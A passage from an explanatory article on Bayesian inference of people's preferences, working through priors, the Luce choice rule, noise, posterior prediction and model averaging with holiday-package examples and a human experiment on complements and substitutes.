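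This supplies the goal, which causal knowledge of the goods does not specify. It also preserves the reason for a preference, which a utility function over bundles loses. Such a function can represent that Miriam wants wheels when she has a frame, but not that she wants them in order to ride. If she starts working from home, a learner who knows her reason will expect her to lose interest in both parts, while a learner with only the function will have no grounds to change its prediction.

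But the approach needs a lot of information. The probabilities in the formula are the agent's own, so if Miriam believes the vaccine is useless, it is worth nothing to her however well it works. The learner also has to find some other way to discover basic values, which have no further reasons behind them. John may like the beach because it relaxes him, for example, but have no further reason for wanting to relax. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected values, which makes it plausible that people's values depend on one another in the way he describes. This evidence doesn't show that an observer could reconstruct the connections, and the paper doesn't test this.

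### How much the prior matters

The fewer choices the learner sees, the more its conclusions depend on the prior. Suppose there are only two candidate forms, and each choice the agent makes is three times as probable under complements as under the other form. The table shows the posterior probability of complements for four priors.

| Prior for complements | After 1 choice | After 3 choices | After 10 choices |
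|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | above 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three learners practically agree after ten choices, but they still disagree about almost everything after one. Bergen and colleagues gave their participants only one choice. John's choice of three beach days and four cruise days over four beach days and two cruise days is also much weaker evidence than the choices in the table, because it is consistent with each of the three forms for most values of α. It will therefore change a learner's beliefs about John's form very little.

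The learner in the last row can never recover from a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. This mistake is easy to make. Someone who copied Andreoni and Miller's shares into a prior would give Cobb-Douglas a probability of zero and then misclassify the five Berkeley students who had those preferences, even after seeing all 50 of their decisions.

The travel agent's rule of adding one to each count keeps the probability of an unseen form above zero. After 176 agents, none with Cobb-Douglas preferences, the rule still gives Cobb-Douglas a probability of 1/179. Five choices that are each three times as probable under Cobb-Douglas as under the other forms would then raise that probability above one half.

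A Beta(2,2) prior has a milder version of the same problem, since its density is zero when α is exactly 0 or 1. A learner who uses it can never conclude that someone is perfectly selfish, but with enough observed choices it can get arbitrarily close to that conclusion. No number of choices would bring it close to a utility function that is unlike anything on its list.

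## How does an observed choice change the learner's beliefs?

John chose three beach days and four cruise days over four beach days and two cruise days. To update on this choice, the learner needs its probability under each hypothesis, which combines one form of utility function with one weight. A utility function only determines which bundle is better, so the learner also needs a rule for how often the agent picks the better bundle.

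### The Luce rule

Bergen and colleagues use the *Luce rule*, named after the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β · u(c)), so

P(c) = exp(β · u(c)) / (sum of exp(β · u) over all the options)

When there are only two options, x and y, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · u(x)) gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [u(x) − u(y)]))

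This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, applied to β times the difference in utility. Adding ten to every utility would not change the result, because the difference would stay the same.

The *noise parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. The table shows how often she does so for several differences in utility between the two options.

| Difference in utility | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 15 |
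|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 62% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | over 99.99% |

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, so the learner can infer nothing from her choices. When β is 2, she often chooses the worse bundle if the two have similar utility, but rarely if one is much better. Bergen and colleagues set β to 15, so she almost always chooses the better bundle unless the two are very close in utility.

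The learner can also use the rule to infer the size of a utility difference from how often the agent makes mistakes. The odds of choosing x over y are exp(β × difference), where the difference is the utility of x minus the utility of y. An agent who takes coffee over tea nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, so β times the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Coffee's utility is therefore about 1.1 higher than tea's if β is 2, but only about 0.15 higher if β is 15.

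### Why this rule and not another

Many other curves also rise from 0 to 1, so this one needs some defence. Luce's argument starts from the axiom that adding or removing other options should leave the odds between two options unchanged. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as a consequence of the rule.

The property is wrong for some menus. Suppose John treats beach and cruise days as substitutes, with α at 0.5 and β at 2. He picks (3, 4) over (4, 2) 73% of the time. If the travel agent lists the (4, 2) package a second time under another name, his probability of picking (3, 4) falls to 58% under the Luce rule, although he has nothing new to choose from. Choices between two distinct bundles avoid this problem.

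Economists derive the same formula by supposing that the agent always takes the option she values most, but that its value to her includes things the observer can't see, such as a friend's recommendation. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains that if these hidden values follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer should expect choices that obey the Luce rule. The agent takes x over y when x's advantage in visible utility exceeds y's advantage in hidden value. The formula follows because the difference between two independent Gumbel values has a logistic distribution. On this reading, the agent makes no mistakes, and her choices look noisy only because the observer can't see everything that affects them.

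*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a third derivation of the Luce rule, for a person who settles for something good enough. Suppose an observer knows only how far the person's average result falls short of the best available. Among all the choice probabilities that match this shortfall, the Luce rule gives the most spread-out ones, so it adds the fewest assumptions. A smaller shortfall requires a larger β.

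These derivations show that the rule is reasonable when the observer knows little about why the agent errs, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way.

### John's first choice

Suppose a learner doesn't know how beach days and cruise days combine for John and gives each of the three forms a prior of 1/3. To keep the arithmetic short, let the weight α be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The Beta(2,2) density at these points is 1.125, 1.5 and 1.125, and dividing by the total gives prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Combining the three forms with the three weights gives nine hypotheses, each with a prior of 13.3% if α is 0.5 and 10% otherwise. Let β be 2, so that mistakes are common enough to matter.

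If John treats the goods as substitutes, with α = 0.25, his utility is 3.75 for (3, 4) and 2.5 for (4, 2). The difference is 1.25, and the logistic function of 2 × 1.25 is 0.924. The table gives the same calculation for every hypothesis.

| Form | α | Prior | Utility of (3, 4) minus (4, 2) | Probability of John's choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.25 | 10.0% | 1.25 | 0.924 | 13.7% |
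| Substitutes | 0.5 | 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.731 | 14.4% |
| Substitutes | 0.75 | 10.0% | −0.25 | 0.378 | 5.6% |
| Complements | 0.25 | 10.0% | −0.25 | 0.378 | 5.6% |
| Complements | 0.5 | 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.731 | 14.4% |
| Complements | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.731 | 10.8% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.25 | 10.0% | 1.34 | 0.936 | 13.8% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.5 | 13.3% | 0.64 | 0.781 | 15.4% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.75 | 10.0% | −0.14 | 0.431 | 6.4% |

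To compare whole forms, the learner needs the probability of the choice under each form when the weight is unknown. This is the form's *marginal likelihood*, the average of the probabilities in the table, weighted by the prior on α:

P(choice | form) = sum over α of P(α | form) × P(choice | form, α)

The marginal likelihood for substitutes is 0.3 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.378 = 0.683. The same calculation gives 0.625 for complements and 0.722 for Cobb-Douglas. Since the three forms had equal prior probabilities, each one's posterior probability is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum of all three. The posteriors round to 34% for substitutes, 31% for complements and 36% for Cobb-Douglas.

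So the learner has found out almost nothing about the form. The best of the three marginal likelihoods is only 1.16 times the worst.

The learner has found out more about the weight, α. If the goods are substitutes, the probability that α is 0.75 falls from 30% to 17%, and the probability that it is 0.25 rises from 30% to 41%. If they are complements, the probability that α is 0.25 falls from 30% to 18%.

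These shifts have the same meaning, although they look contradictory, because both weights that became less probable imply that John wants plenty of beach days. The learner has inferred that John is probably not so keen on the beach, whichever form his utility function takes.

### John's second choice

Suppose John books another holiday and chooses four beach days and four cruise days over ten beach days and two cruise days. He has given up six days on the beach for two more on the cruise. This choice, which is not from the 2010 experiment, separates the forms of utility function much better.

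The posteriors from the first choice become the priors for this one.

| Form | α | Before | Utility of (4, 4) | Utility of (10, 2) | Probability of John's choice | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.25 | 13.7% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.500 | 14.9% |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 14.4% | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.018 | 0.6% |
| Substitutes | 0.75 | 5.6% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |
| Complements | 0.25 | 5.6% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.269 | 3.3% |
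| Complements | 0.5 | 14.4% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.881 | 27.7% |
| Complements | 0.75 | 10.8% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.731 | 17.3% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.25 | 13.8% | 4.00 | 2.99 | 0.883 | 26.7% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.5 | 15.4% | 4.00 | 4.47 | 0.280 | 9.4% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.75 | 6.4% | 4.00 | 6.69 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

Adding up the rows for each form gives 16% for substitutes, 48% for complements and 36% for Cobb-Douglas.

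The probability of substitutes with α at 0.5 falls the most, from 14.4% to 0.6%. Under this hypothesis, a beach day and a cruise day are worth the same to John, and each keeps its value however many he has, so twelve days of holiday are much better than eight. He would have had to make a bad mistake to choose the eight. With α at 0.75, the mistake would have been even worse.

The choice rules out substitutes except at α = 0.25. At that value, a cruise day is worth exactly three beach days, so the two packages tie and John chooses either one with probability 0.5. This hypothesis rises slightly, from 13.7% to 14.9%, because a hypothesis gains probability whenever it gave the observed choice a higher probability than the learner's overall average, which was 0.46 here.

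The choice supports complements because most of the extra beach days are useless under those preferences. With α at 0.5, John can combine only two of the ten beach days with his two cruise days, so he prefers four of each. With α at 0.75, he wants three cruise days per beach day and likes (10, 2) even less. He would have preferred (10, 2) only with α at 0.25, where he wants more beach days than cruise days.

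Total belief in Cobb-Douglas barely changes from 36%, but much of it moves to α = 0.25 from the other two weights. With α at 0.25, John cares enough about the cruise to take the balanced package. At the other two weights, ten beach days make up for the shortage of cruise days, so we would expect him to choose the package that offers them.

### Why one good weight is not enough

In this example, the most accurate single hypothesis is a Cobb-Douglas one, but complements end up as the more probable form. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices at each weight shows why.

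| Form | Both choices, α = 0.25 | Both choices, α = 0.5 | Both choices, α = 0.75 | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| Complements | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.34 |

A learner that compared the forms only at their best weights would choose Cobb-Douglas, at 0.83 against 0.64. But it would have picked those weights after seeing John's choices. The prior gave Cobb-Douglas's best weight, α = 0.25, a probability of only 0.3, and Cobb-Douglas made the pair of choices unlikely at the other two weights. Complements predicted the pair fairly well at two weights with a combined prior probability of 0.7.

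The reasoning is easier to see with a larger β. When β is 15, the probability of a choice is close to 1 under a hypothesis where the chosen bundle has higher utility and close to 0 under one where it has lower utility, unless the bundles are nearly tied. A form's marginal likelihood is then roughly the share of its prior on weights that give the chosen bundle higher utility. This is 0.7 for complements, 0.3 for Cobb-Douglas and 0.15 for substitutes, since the tie counts as half. The posteriors are 61% for complements, 26% for Cobb-Douglas and 13% for substitutes.

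Statisticians call this effect the *Bayesian Occam's razor*. It penalizes a form for spreading probability over outcomes that did not happen. People often describe it as a penalty for having more parameters, but all three forms here have one. John could have made four different pairs of choices. Under Cobb-Douglas, the most likely pair is different for each of the three values of α, and only one of those three is the pair he made.

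Lucas and colleagues use the razor to explain how toddlers' understanding of other people's tastes changes. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand for food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of what the 14-month-olds offered and 69% of what the 18-month-olds offered. Lucas and colleagues compare a simple model, in which everybody likes the same things, with a flexible one, in which each person has separate tastes. Tastes within a toddler's family are similar, so the simple model explains a small number of choices well, while the flexible one spreads some of its probability over disagreements the toddler hasn't seen. As choices accumulate, small but reliable differences between people favour the flexible model.

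Their simulations reproduce the shift imperfectly. With very few observed choices, they favour the flexible model, but the experiment shows no sign of this early phase. Giving the simple model a prior of 0.9 brings the predictions closer to the children's behaviour, but this is an adjustment after the fact.

How well Occam's razor works here depends on the prior over the weight α. If the learner had known from the start that α was 0.25, it would not have had to average over possible values, and the same choices would have given a posterior of 59% for Cobb-Douglas, 33% for substitutes and 7% for complements.

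### How much noise to assume

Bergen and colleagues chose β = 15 by fitting the model to their participants' judgements, as they did for the prior on the weight. The mean squared error ranged from 0.04 to 0.1 as they varied β between 0.1 and 20. They didn't measure how reliably anyone chooses, so 15 at best describes how reliable people expect others to be, in a model with these particular utility functions. The value can only be interpreted relative to the units of utility.

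Neither β = 2 nor β = 15 is quite believable for John. Under substitutes or Cobb-Douglas, a bundle with k units of each good has a utility of k whatever the weight. With β at 2, John would therefore choose one day of each over two days of each at the same price about 12% of the time, which nobody does. With β at 15, he would do so about three times in ten million, which is more sensible, but he would also be nearly infallible on hard trade-offs between beaches and cruises. A single β determines how often he makes both kinds of mistake, although real people find it much easier to choose between one and two days of each than to make those trade-offs.

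Developers also use the same formula in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where they train a chatbot on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They usually hold β fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and its usual value is 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose John treats the goods as substitutes with α at 0.75, but booked (3, 4) by ticking the wrong box. With β at 2, the true hypothesis gives his choice a probability of 0.38, so the learner's belief in it falls somewhat but can easily recover. With β at 15 the probability is 0.023, and with β at 30 it is about 1 in 1,800. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood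 of the agent's true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. It recommends erring on the low side, which keeps the learner from becoming overconfident and does little harm even when the agent makes no mistakes.

Another safeguard is to allow for lapses. The survey describes a version in which the person follows the Luce rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so each of two options has a probability of at least 0.05. John's choice of (4, 4) over (10, 2) would then count heavily against substitutes with α at 0.75, but no single lapse could effectively rule out a hypothesis.

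A low β makes an agent's preferences harder to learn because its choices are noisier. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, simulated 945 pairs in which one program chose between two ways of splitting a payoff and another inferred how much weight the chooser gave to the other person's share. They write the Luce rule with a "temperature", which is 1/β. By the last three of 24 rounds, the inferred and true values correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 for the least noisy third of choosers, depending on how firm the learner's prior was, and at 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest third.

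The learner can also infer β along with everything else, but different combinations of β and the weight α can explain the same choices. Suppose John faces (3, 4) and (4, 2) many times and picks (3, 4) in seven cases out of ten. If the goods are substitutes, this fits β = 2 with α at about 0.53 and β = 15 with α at about 0.65 equally well. Repeating this choice would not show which pair is correct. Offering John two days of each against one day of each would help, because the difference in utility is then 1 at any weight, so his error rate depends only on β.

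Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer β in this way for language models playing games about shared resources. They estimate it together with the models' preferences, a lapse rate and three other features of how the models decide. For each game, they ran 100 scenarios ten times each to measure how noisy the answers to an identical question are, and 400 more scenarios once each for breadth. They interpret β as a measure of how closely choices follow the utilities in the learner's model, so a low value could come from careless choosing or from slight errors in those utilities.

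### Computing the posterior

Three weights are convenient for a worked example, but α can be any number between 0 and 1. The marginal likelihood is then an integral over α, which has no simple general solution for the Luce rule with these utility functions.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation on a finer grid, with many weights instead of three. With nineteen weights, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, the posterior after John's first choice is still 34% for substitutes, 31% for complements and 36% for Cobb-Douglas. After his second choice, it is 17%, 45% and 38%, respectively. The three-weight results differ from these by at most three percentage points.

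A full grid is enough for one weight and three forms, because a computer can update 57 hypotheses instantly. But each added parameter multiplies the number of grid points. Stanley and colleagues tested models with up to nine parameters and nine grid values for each, which makes up to 9⁹, or about 387 million, points to recalculate after every choice. For their larger models they used a *particle filter*, which keeps a much smaller sample of points and reweights them after each choice. In every test, its results had a correlation above 0.993 with those of the full grid.

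Bergen and colleagues used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that draw samples from the posterior without listing every hypothesis. Their version, the Metropolis-Hastings method, works like this in its basic form:

1. Start at any hypothesis and multiply its prior by its likelihood.
2. Propose another hypothesis at random, for instance by adding a small random amount to α, and do the same multiplication.
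3. If the new product is larger, move there. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay and count the current hypothesis again.
4. Repeat many thousands of times.

In the three-weight example, after both choices, the product is 0.258 for complements at α = 0.5 and 0.139 for substitutes at α = 0.25, leaving out the factor of 1/3 that all the forms share. If the program is at the complements hypothesis and the proposed move is to the substitutes one, it should accept with probability 0.139/0.258, or 0.54. It should always accept the reverse move. In the long run, the program spends 28% of its steps at the first hypothesis and 15% at the second, which are their posterior probabilities. With a continuous α, a histogram of the visited weights approximates the posterior distribution.

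The method doesn't have to compute the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule, which would take the most computation. The sum cancels when the program divides one product by another.

The samples are only an approximation, and successive ones are correlated because each starts from the last. With a thousand independent samples, the 48% for complements would have an uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points, and the correlation makes it larger. Programmers usually also discard the early steps because they depend on where the program started.

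Moving between forms is harder for the program. Suppose it is at complements with α = 0.75, which fits John's choices well, and it proposes switching to substitutes with the same weight. Substitutes fit very badly at that weight, so the program should accept about one such proposal in four thousand. It could spend a very long time in one form before moving to another, and its estimate of the forms' posteriors would be poor. One can instead draw many weights from the prior for each form separately and average the probability of the observed choices over them, which estimates each form's marginal likelihood directly. Bergen and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their priors nearly determined the form, leaving only the weight to infer.

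## How does the learner predict a new choice while several hypotheses remain?

After John's first choice, the learner's most probable hypothesis had a posterior of only 15%. John must now choose between five days each of beach and cruise, (5, 5), and eight beach days with two cruise days, (8, 2). The learner can still predict what he will do by working out the probability of each option under every hypothesis and averaging, with the posteriors as weights. This average is the *posterior predictive*:

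P(new choice | past choices) = sum over forms of P(form | past choices) × ∫ P(new choice | form, α) × p(α | form, past choices) dα

The integral averages over the weight α within one form, and the sum averages over the forms. In the running example, α has only three possible values, so the integral is a sum of three terms. The table gives the probability that John takes (5, 5) under each of the nine hypotheses, with β = 2 as before.

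| Form | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Complements | 38% | 95% | 82% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 99% | 88% | 21% |

If the goods are substitutes, then after the first choice the three weights have probabilities of 0.41, 0.43 and 0.17. The prediction for that form is about 0.41 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.17 × 0.05, or 61%. The next table gives the same average for every form at each stage. The last row averages across the forms, weighted by their posteriors.

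| Probability of (5, 5) | Before any choice | After the first choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 50% | 61% | 94% |
| Complements | 74% | 80% | 87% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 71% | 80% | 96% |
| All three forms | 65% | 74% | 91% |

The learner has to average the choice probabilities across the possible weights, rather than predict from the average weight. Under substitutes, the average value of α after the first choice is 0.44. An agent with exactly that weight would take (5, 5) 67% of the time, while averaging the probabilities gives 61%. Predicting from the average weight treats John as having a mild preference for (5, 5), when he may well have a strong preference one way or the other.

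With a continuous weight and β = 15, the integral is approximately a ratio of two prior probabilities. Under Cobb-Douglas, John's first choice requires α to be below 0.707, and taking (5, 5) requires it to be below 0.661. The Beta(2,2) prior gives these ranges probabilities of 0.792 and 0.733, so the predicted probability that he takes (5, 5) is roughly 0.733/0.792, or 93%. Bergen and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the predictions of the hypotheses they sampled.

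### The same average over a population

The posterior predictive makes the learner's model a mixed multinomial logit. Multinomial logit is the Luce rule with each option's utility written as a weighted sum of its attributes, and the mixed version averages the choice probabilities over a distribution of those weights. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, interpret the distribution as differences in taste across a population.

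Suppose a travel company has a thousand customers, and the share who fit each of the nine hypotheses equals that hypothesis's probability for John after his first choice. About 740 of them would take (5, 5). The arithmetic is the same as for John, but the company averages over customers with different preferences, while the learner averages over preferences that John might have. More choices from John would eventually concentrate the learner's beliefs on a few hypotheses, whereas more customers would only help the company measure more accurately how varied its customers are.

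Econometricians call the model a *latent class* model when the distribution covers a finite number of cases, so the nine hypotheses correspond to nine classes of customer. Complements and Cobb-Douglas utilities fit the formula even though they are not weighted sums of beach and cruise days. The modeller can treat a bundle's utility under each hypothesis as one of nine attributes, and give each class a coefficient of β on its own attribute and 0 on the others.

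Both interpretations appear in Revelt and Train (1999), *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, a study of households choosing an electricity supplier. Revelt and Train first estimate the distribution of tastes across households from all their choices. They then combine it with one household's choices to get a distribution of that household's tastes. The first distribution corresponds to the learner's prior and the second to its posterior.

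For a series of choices, McFadden and Train multiply the probabilities within each set of tastes before averaging. Suppose John chooses between (5, 5) and (8, 2) twice. The probability that he takes (5, 5) both times is 63%. Squaring the 74% probability for a single choice would give only 54%, because it ignores the fact that his tastes are the same both times. If John takes (5, 5) the first time, the learner's probability that he takes it again is 63% divided by 74%, or 85%.

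Mixing also reduces the Luce rule's problem with duplicate options. If the travel agent lists (8, 2) twice under different names, a single Luce chooser who had taken (5, 5) 74% of the time would take it only 58% of the time. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, the figure is 66%, because under several of them John strongly prefers one bundle and a second copy of the other hardly changes his choice.

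McFadden and Train prove a much more general result. Under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate, as closely as one likes, the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a utility that is partly hidden from the observer. But the modeller has to be free to choose the attributes and the distribution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a close approximation from three fixed forms with one weight each. It also doesn't show how to choose the attributes and the distribution, or how many terms are enough.

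### Betting on the most probable hypothesis

A simpler learner would use only the most probable hypothesis. After John's first choice, that hypothesis is Cobb-Douglas with α at 0.5, which gives (5, 5) a probability of 88%. The learner would predict (5, 5) and calculate a 12% chance of being wrong. If the nine posteriors are right, the chance is 26%, more than twice as high.

Statisticians also worry about picking one model and then reasoning as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues say in *Bayesian model averaging* that this practice leads to overconfident inferences and decisions that are riskier than the analyst thinks.

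The reason is that John may make a mistake and the learner may have the wrong utility function. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is its variance, p(1−p). After the first choice, the averaged prediction has a variance of 0.194. Of this, 0.109 is the average noise from John's mistakes across the hypotheses, and 0.085 comes from the differences between the hypotheses' predictions. The simpler learner's variance is 0.105, so it allows for roughly the right amount of noise but ignores the possibility that its utility function is wrong.

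The learner isn't always overconfident, though. Before any choice, the three hypotheses with α at 0.5 tie for first place, and they give (5, 5) probabilities of 50%, 95% and 88%. Because of the tie, the learner would have no good reason to pick substitutes, but if it did, its 50% would be less confident than the average of 65%.

As a compromise, the learner can choose the most probable form and average over its weights. After the first choice, this predicts 80%, about halfway between the other two methods. Bergen and colleagues did much the same, because their priors nearly determined the form.

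How far apart the two methods are depends on two things:

best hypothesis's prediction − averaged prediction = (1 − posterior of the best hypothesis) × (its prediction − the rivals' average prediction)

After the first choice, the gap between the best hypothesis's prediction and the average over all hypotheses is 0.85 × (0.88 − 0.71), or 14 percentage points. The gap closes if one hypothesis has nearly all the probability or if the other hypotheses come to make the same prediction. After the second choice, the best hypothesis is complements with α at 0.5, which gives (5, 5) a probability of 95%, against the average of 91%. That hypothesis still has a posterior of only 28%, so the gap has narrowed mostly because the average prediction of the other hypotheses has risen from 71% to 89%.

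If the true hypothesis is on the list and the prior is right, no prediction has a lower expected squared error than the average. Here the average's expected squared error after the first choice is 0.194, against 0.215 for the 88% prediction. The simpler learner may easily do better on a single choice, but over many agents like John its error would be larger.

### Confident about the choice, unsure of the form

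After the second choice, the learner is 91% sure that John will take (5, 5), even though the most probable form, complements, has a posterior of only 48%. It can be this confident because nearly all the hypotheses that remain probable give (8, 2) a low utility, though for different reasons. Under complements most of the beach days are useless, under substitutes they are worth little compared with cruise days, and under Cobb-Douglas they can't make up for the short cruise.

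To find a choice that the forms predict differently, we need a package with plenty of the good John seems to like and very little of the other. Suppose he can have either four beach days and four cruise days, or one beach day and twelve cruise days.

| Form, after two choices | Takes (5, 5) over (8, 2) | Takes (4, 4) over (1, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 94% | under 0.1% |
| Complements | 87% | 83% |
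| Cobb-Douglas | 96% | 20% |
| All three forms | 91% | 47% |

If the goods are complements, most of the twelve cruise days are wasted. If they are substitutes, the longer holiday is far better for someone who values a cruise day at three beach days. The averaged prediction is close to 50%, which fairly reflects the learner's uncertainty. The simpler learner, which assumes complements with α at 0.5, gives the balanced package a 95% probability on both questions and cannot detect that the second prediction depends on a guess about the form of the utility function.

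A learner that only has to predict choices like the first one can therefore do well without finding out which form is true. Not knowing the form becomes a problem when the travel agent brings out a new brochure with different kinds of choices.

### Averaging over models of risky choice

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with gambles, because economists have proposed many formulas for how people value money and treat probabilities. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of these formulas to people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles. The best formula for one part of the model depended on the formulas used in the other parts, so a researcher could not safely choose each formula separately.

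Balcombe and Fraser (2015), in *Parametric preference functionals under risk in the gain domain*, reanalysed the data with Bayesian averaging, using 90 people's choices. Each of their models combined four parts:

- one of six functions for how much an amount of money is worth
- one of seven functions for how much a stated probability counts, since people may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger
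- one of three ways of comparing two gambles, such as the difference in their utilities
- one of five rules for turning that comparison into a choice probability, including the logistic curve of the Luce rule

This makes 630 combinations. One of the five rules assumes a constant error rate and depends only on which gamble is better, so the three ways of comparing gambles are equivalent under it, which leaves 546. Balcombe and Fraser added three versions of the *priority heuristic*, which compares the lowest payoffs, then their probabilities, then the highest payoffs, without trading one off against another. They fitted all 549 models to each person separately and to the whole group, about 50,000 estimations in all.

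They compared the models by marginal likelihood, as the learner did with John's forms, and gave every model the same prior. The table shows the results on a log scale, where higher is better. The last column converts them into the probability each model gave to a typical choice (a geometric mean), assuming all 90 people answered all 90 questions. Guessing would give 50%.

| What people have in common | Log marginal likelihood | Typical choice |
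|---|---|---|
| Same model, same parameters | −4,206 | 59.5% |
| Same model, own parameters | −3,531 | 64.7% |
| Own model from all 549, own parameters | −3,634 | 63.9% |
| Own model from a shortlist of six, own parameters | −3,518 | 64.8% |

Letting people have their own parameters helped a lot, but letting them have their own models as well made the result worse, at least with the full list of 549 models. This is another example of Occam's razor, because equal priors on all the models mean that each person's predictions start out spread over many formulas that suit hardly anyone. The quadratic, one of the six money functions, was part of the worst model for 76 of the 90 people. With a hierarchical prior, the learner could have inferred from the other people that such models are rare.

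The shortlist beat the best single model applied to everyone by about 6.4 on the log scale, or odds of nearly 600 to 1. But Balcombe and Fraser found the shortlist by searching the same data, so these odds overstate its advantage. The gain per choice is also tiny.

Marginal likelihood measures prediction in one sense, because it equals the probability of the first choice, times the predicted probability of the second given the first, and so on through the series. For John's two choices, it is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Balcombe and Fraser did not test whether averaging predicts choices left out of the fitting better than each person's best model does, which would be the more direct comparison.

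Averaging was more useful for describing individuals. No single probability function was part of the best model for more than 20 of the 90 people, and the priority heuristic, which fit the group as a whole very poorly, was the best model for five. Balcombe and Fraser drew each person's probability curve by averaging the curves from the different functions, weighting each function by how probable it was for that person. The best model of the whole group had a concave curve, which makes people optimistic about their chances of the larger prize, but only five individuals had a purely concave curve. More were purely pessimistic, and the rest were optimistic about some probabilities and pessimistic about others.

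## Do people and language models infer preferences in this way?

Bergen and colleagues asked people the question about John's second holiday, along with 175 others like it. They recruited 480 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each participant read five or six stories in which someone had chosen one bundle over another and now faced a new pair, and judged which of the new bundles the person should take.

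The researchers wrote four stories about substitutes, four about complements and three about goods that fit the Cobb-Douglas form. They wrote 16 versions of each story, using the same 16 sets of quantities for every story. If people ignored how the goods work together, they would therefore give the same answers to a complements story as to a substitutes story with the same quantities.

In a trial run, participants assumed that larger bundles cost more, so the researchers specified in the final stories that both bundles had the same price. They dropped a twelfth story because equal prices made no sense in it. The remaining 176 questions got about 15 answers each.

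### Complements stand out

Bergen and colleagues ran their model on every story three times, each time putting all of the prior on a different form. They then correlated the model's predictions with people's judgements across the quantities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation. The table shows the average correlation for each group of stories.

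| Stories | Substitutes model | Complements model | Cobb-Douglas model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four about substitutes | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Four about complements | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Three about Cobb-Douglas goods | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The substitutes model fitted best in all four substitutes stories, and the complements model fitted best in three of the four complements stories. In the other complements story, the Cobb-Douglas model did better (0.78 against 0.69). So people seem to distinguish goods that must be used together from goods that can be used separately.

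The results for the Cobb-Douglas stories are less encouraging. The substitutes model fitted two of the three stories best, and the Cobb-Douglas and complements models tied at 0.80 on the third. Bergen and colleagues found no evidence that people distinguish Cobb-Douglas goods from substitutes.

People may not make this distinction, or the experiment may have been poor at detecting it because the two models gave similar predictions for these quantities. Even in the substitutes stories, the Cobb-Douglas model had correlations between 0.69 and 0.87. If each correlation is based on 16 sets of quantities, a value of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.93, so a difference of 0.1 between two models in one story is weak evidence that one fits better. The gap between complements and substitutes is much larger and appears in most of the stories.

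### Simple rules did about as well

People might get similar answers without any utility function. Bergen and colleagues tested this with rules of thumb, two of which did well:

- The *Max Heuristic* assumes that the agent prefers one of the goods and always takes the bundle with more of it.
- The *Crude Ratio Heuristic* treats the ratio of goods in the first chosen bundle as ideal and takes whichever new bundle comes closer to it.

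A more sophisticated ratio rule, which spread its belief over many possible ideal ratios, fitted people's judgements less well than the crude one.

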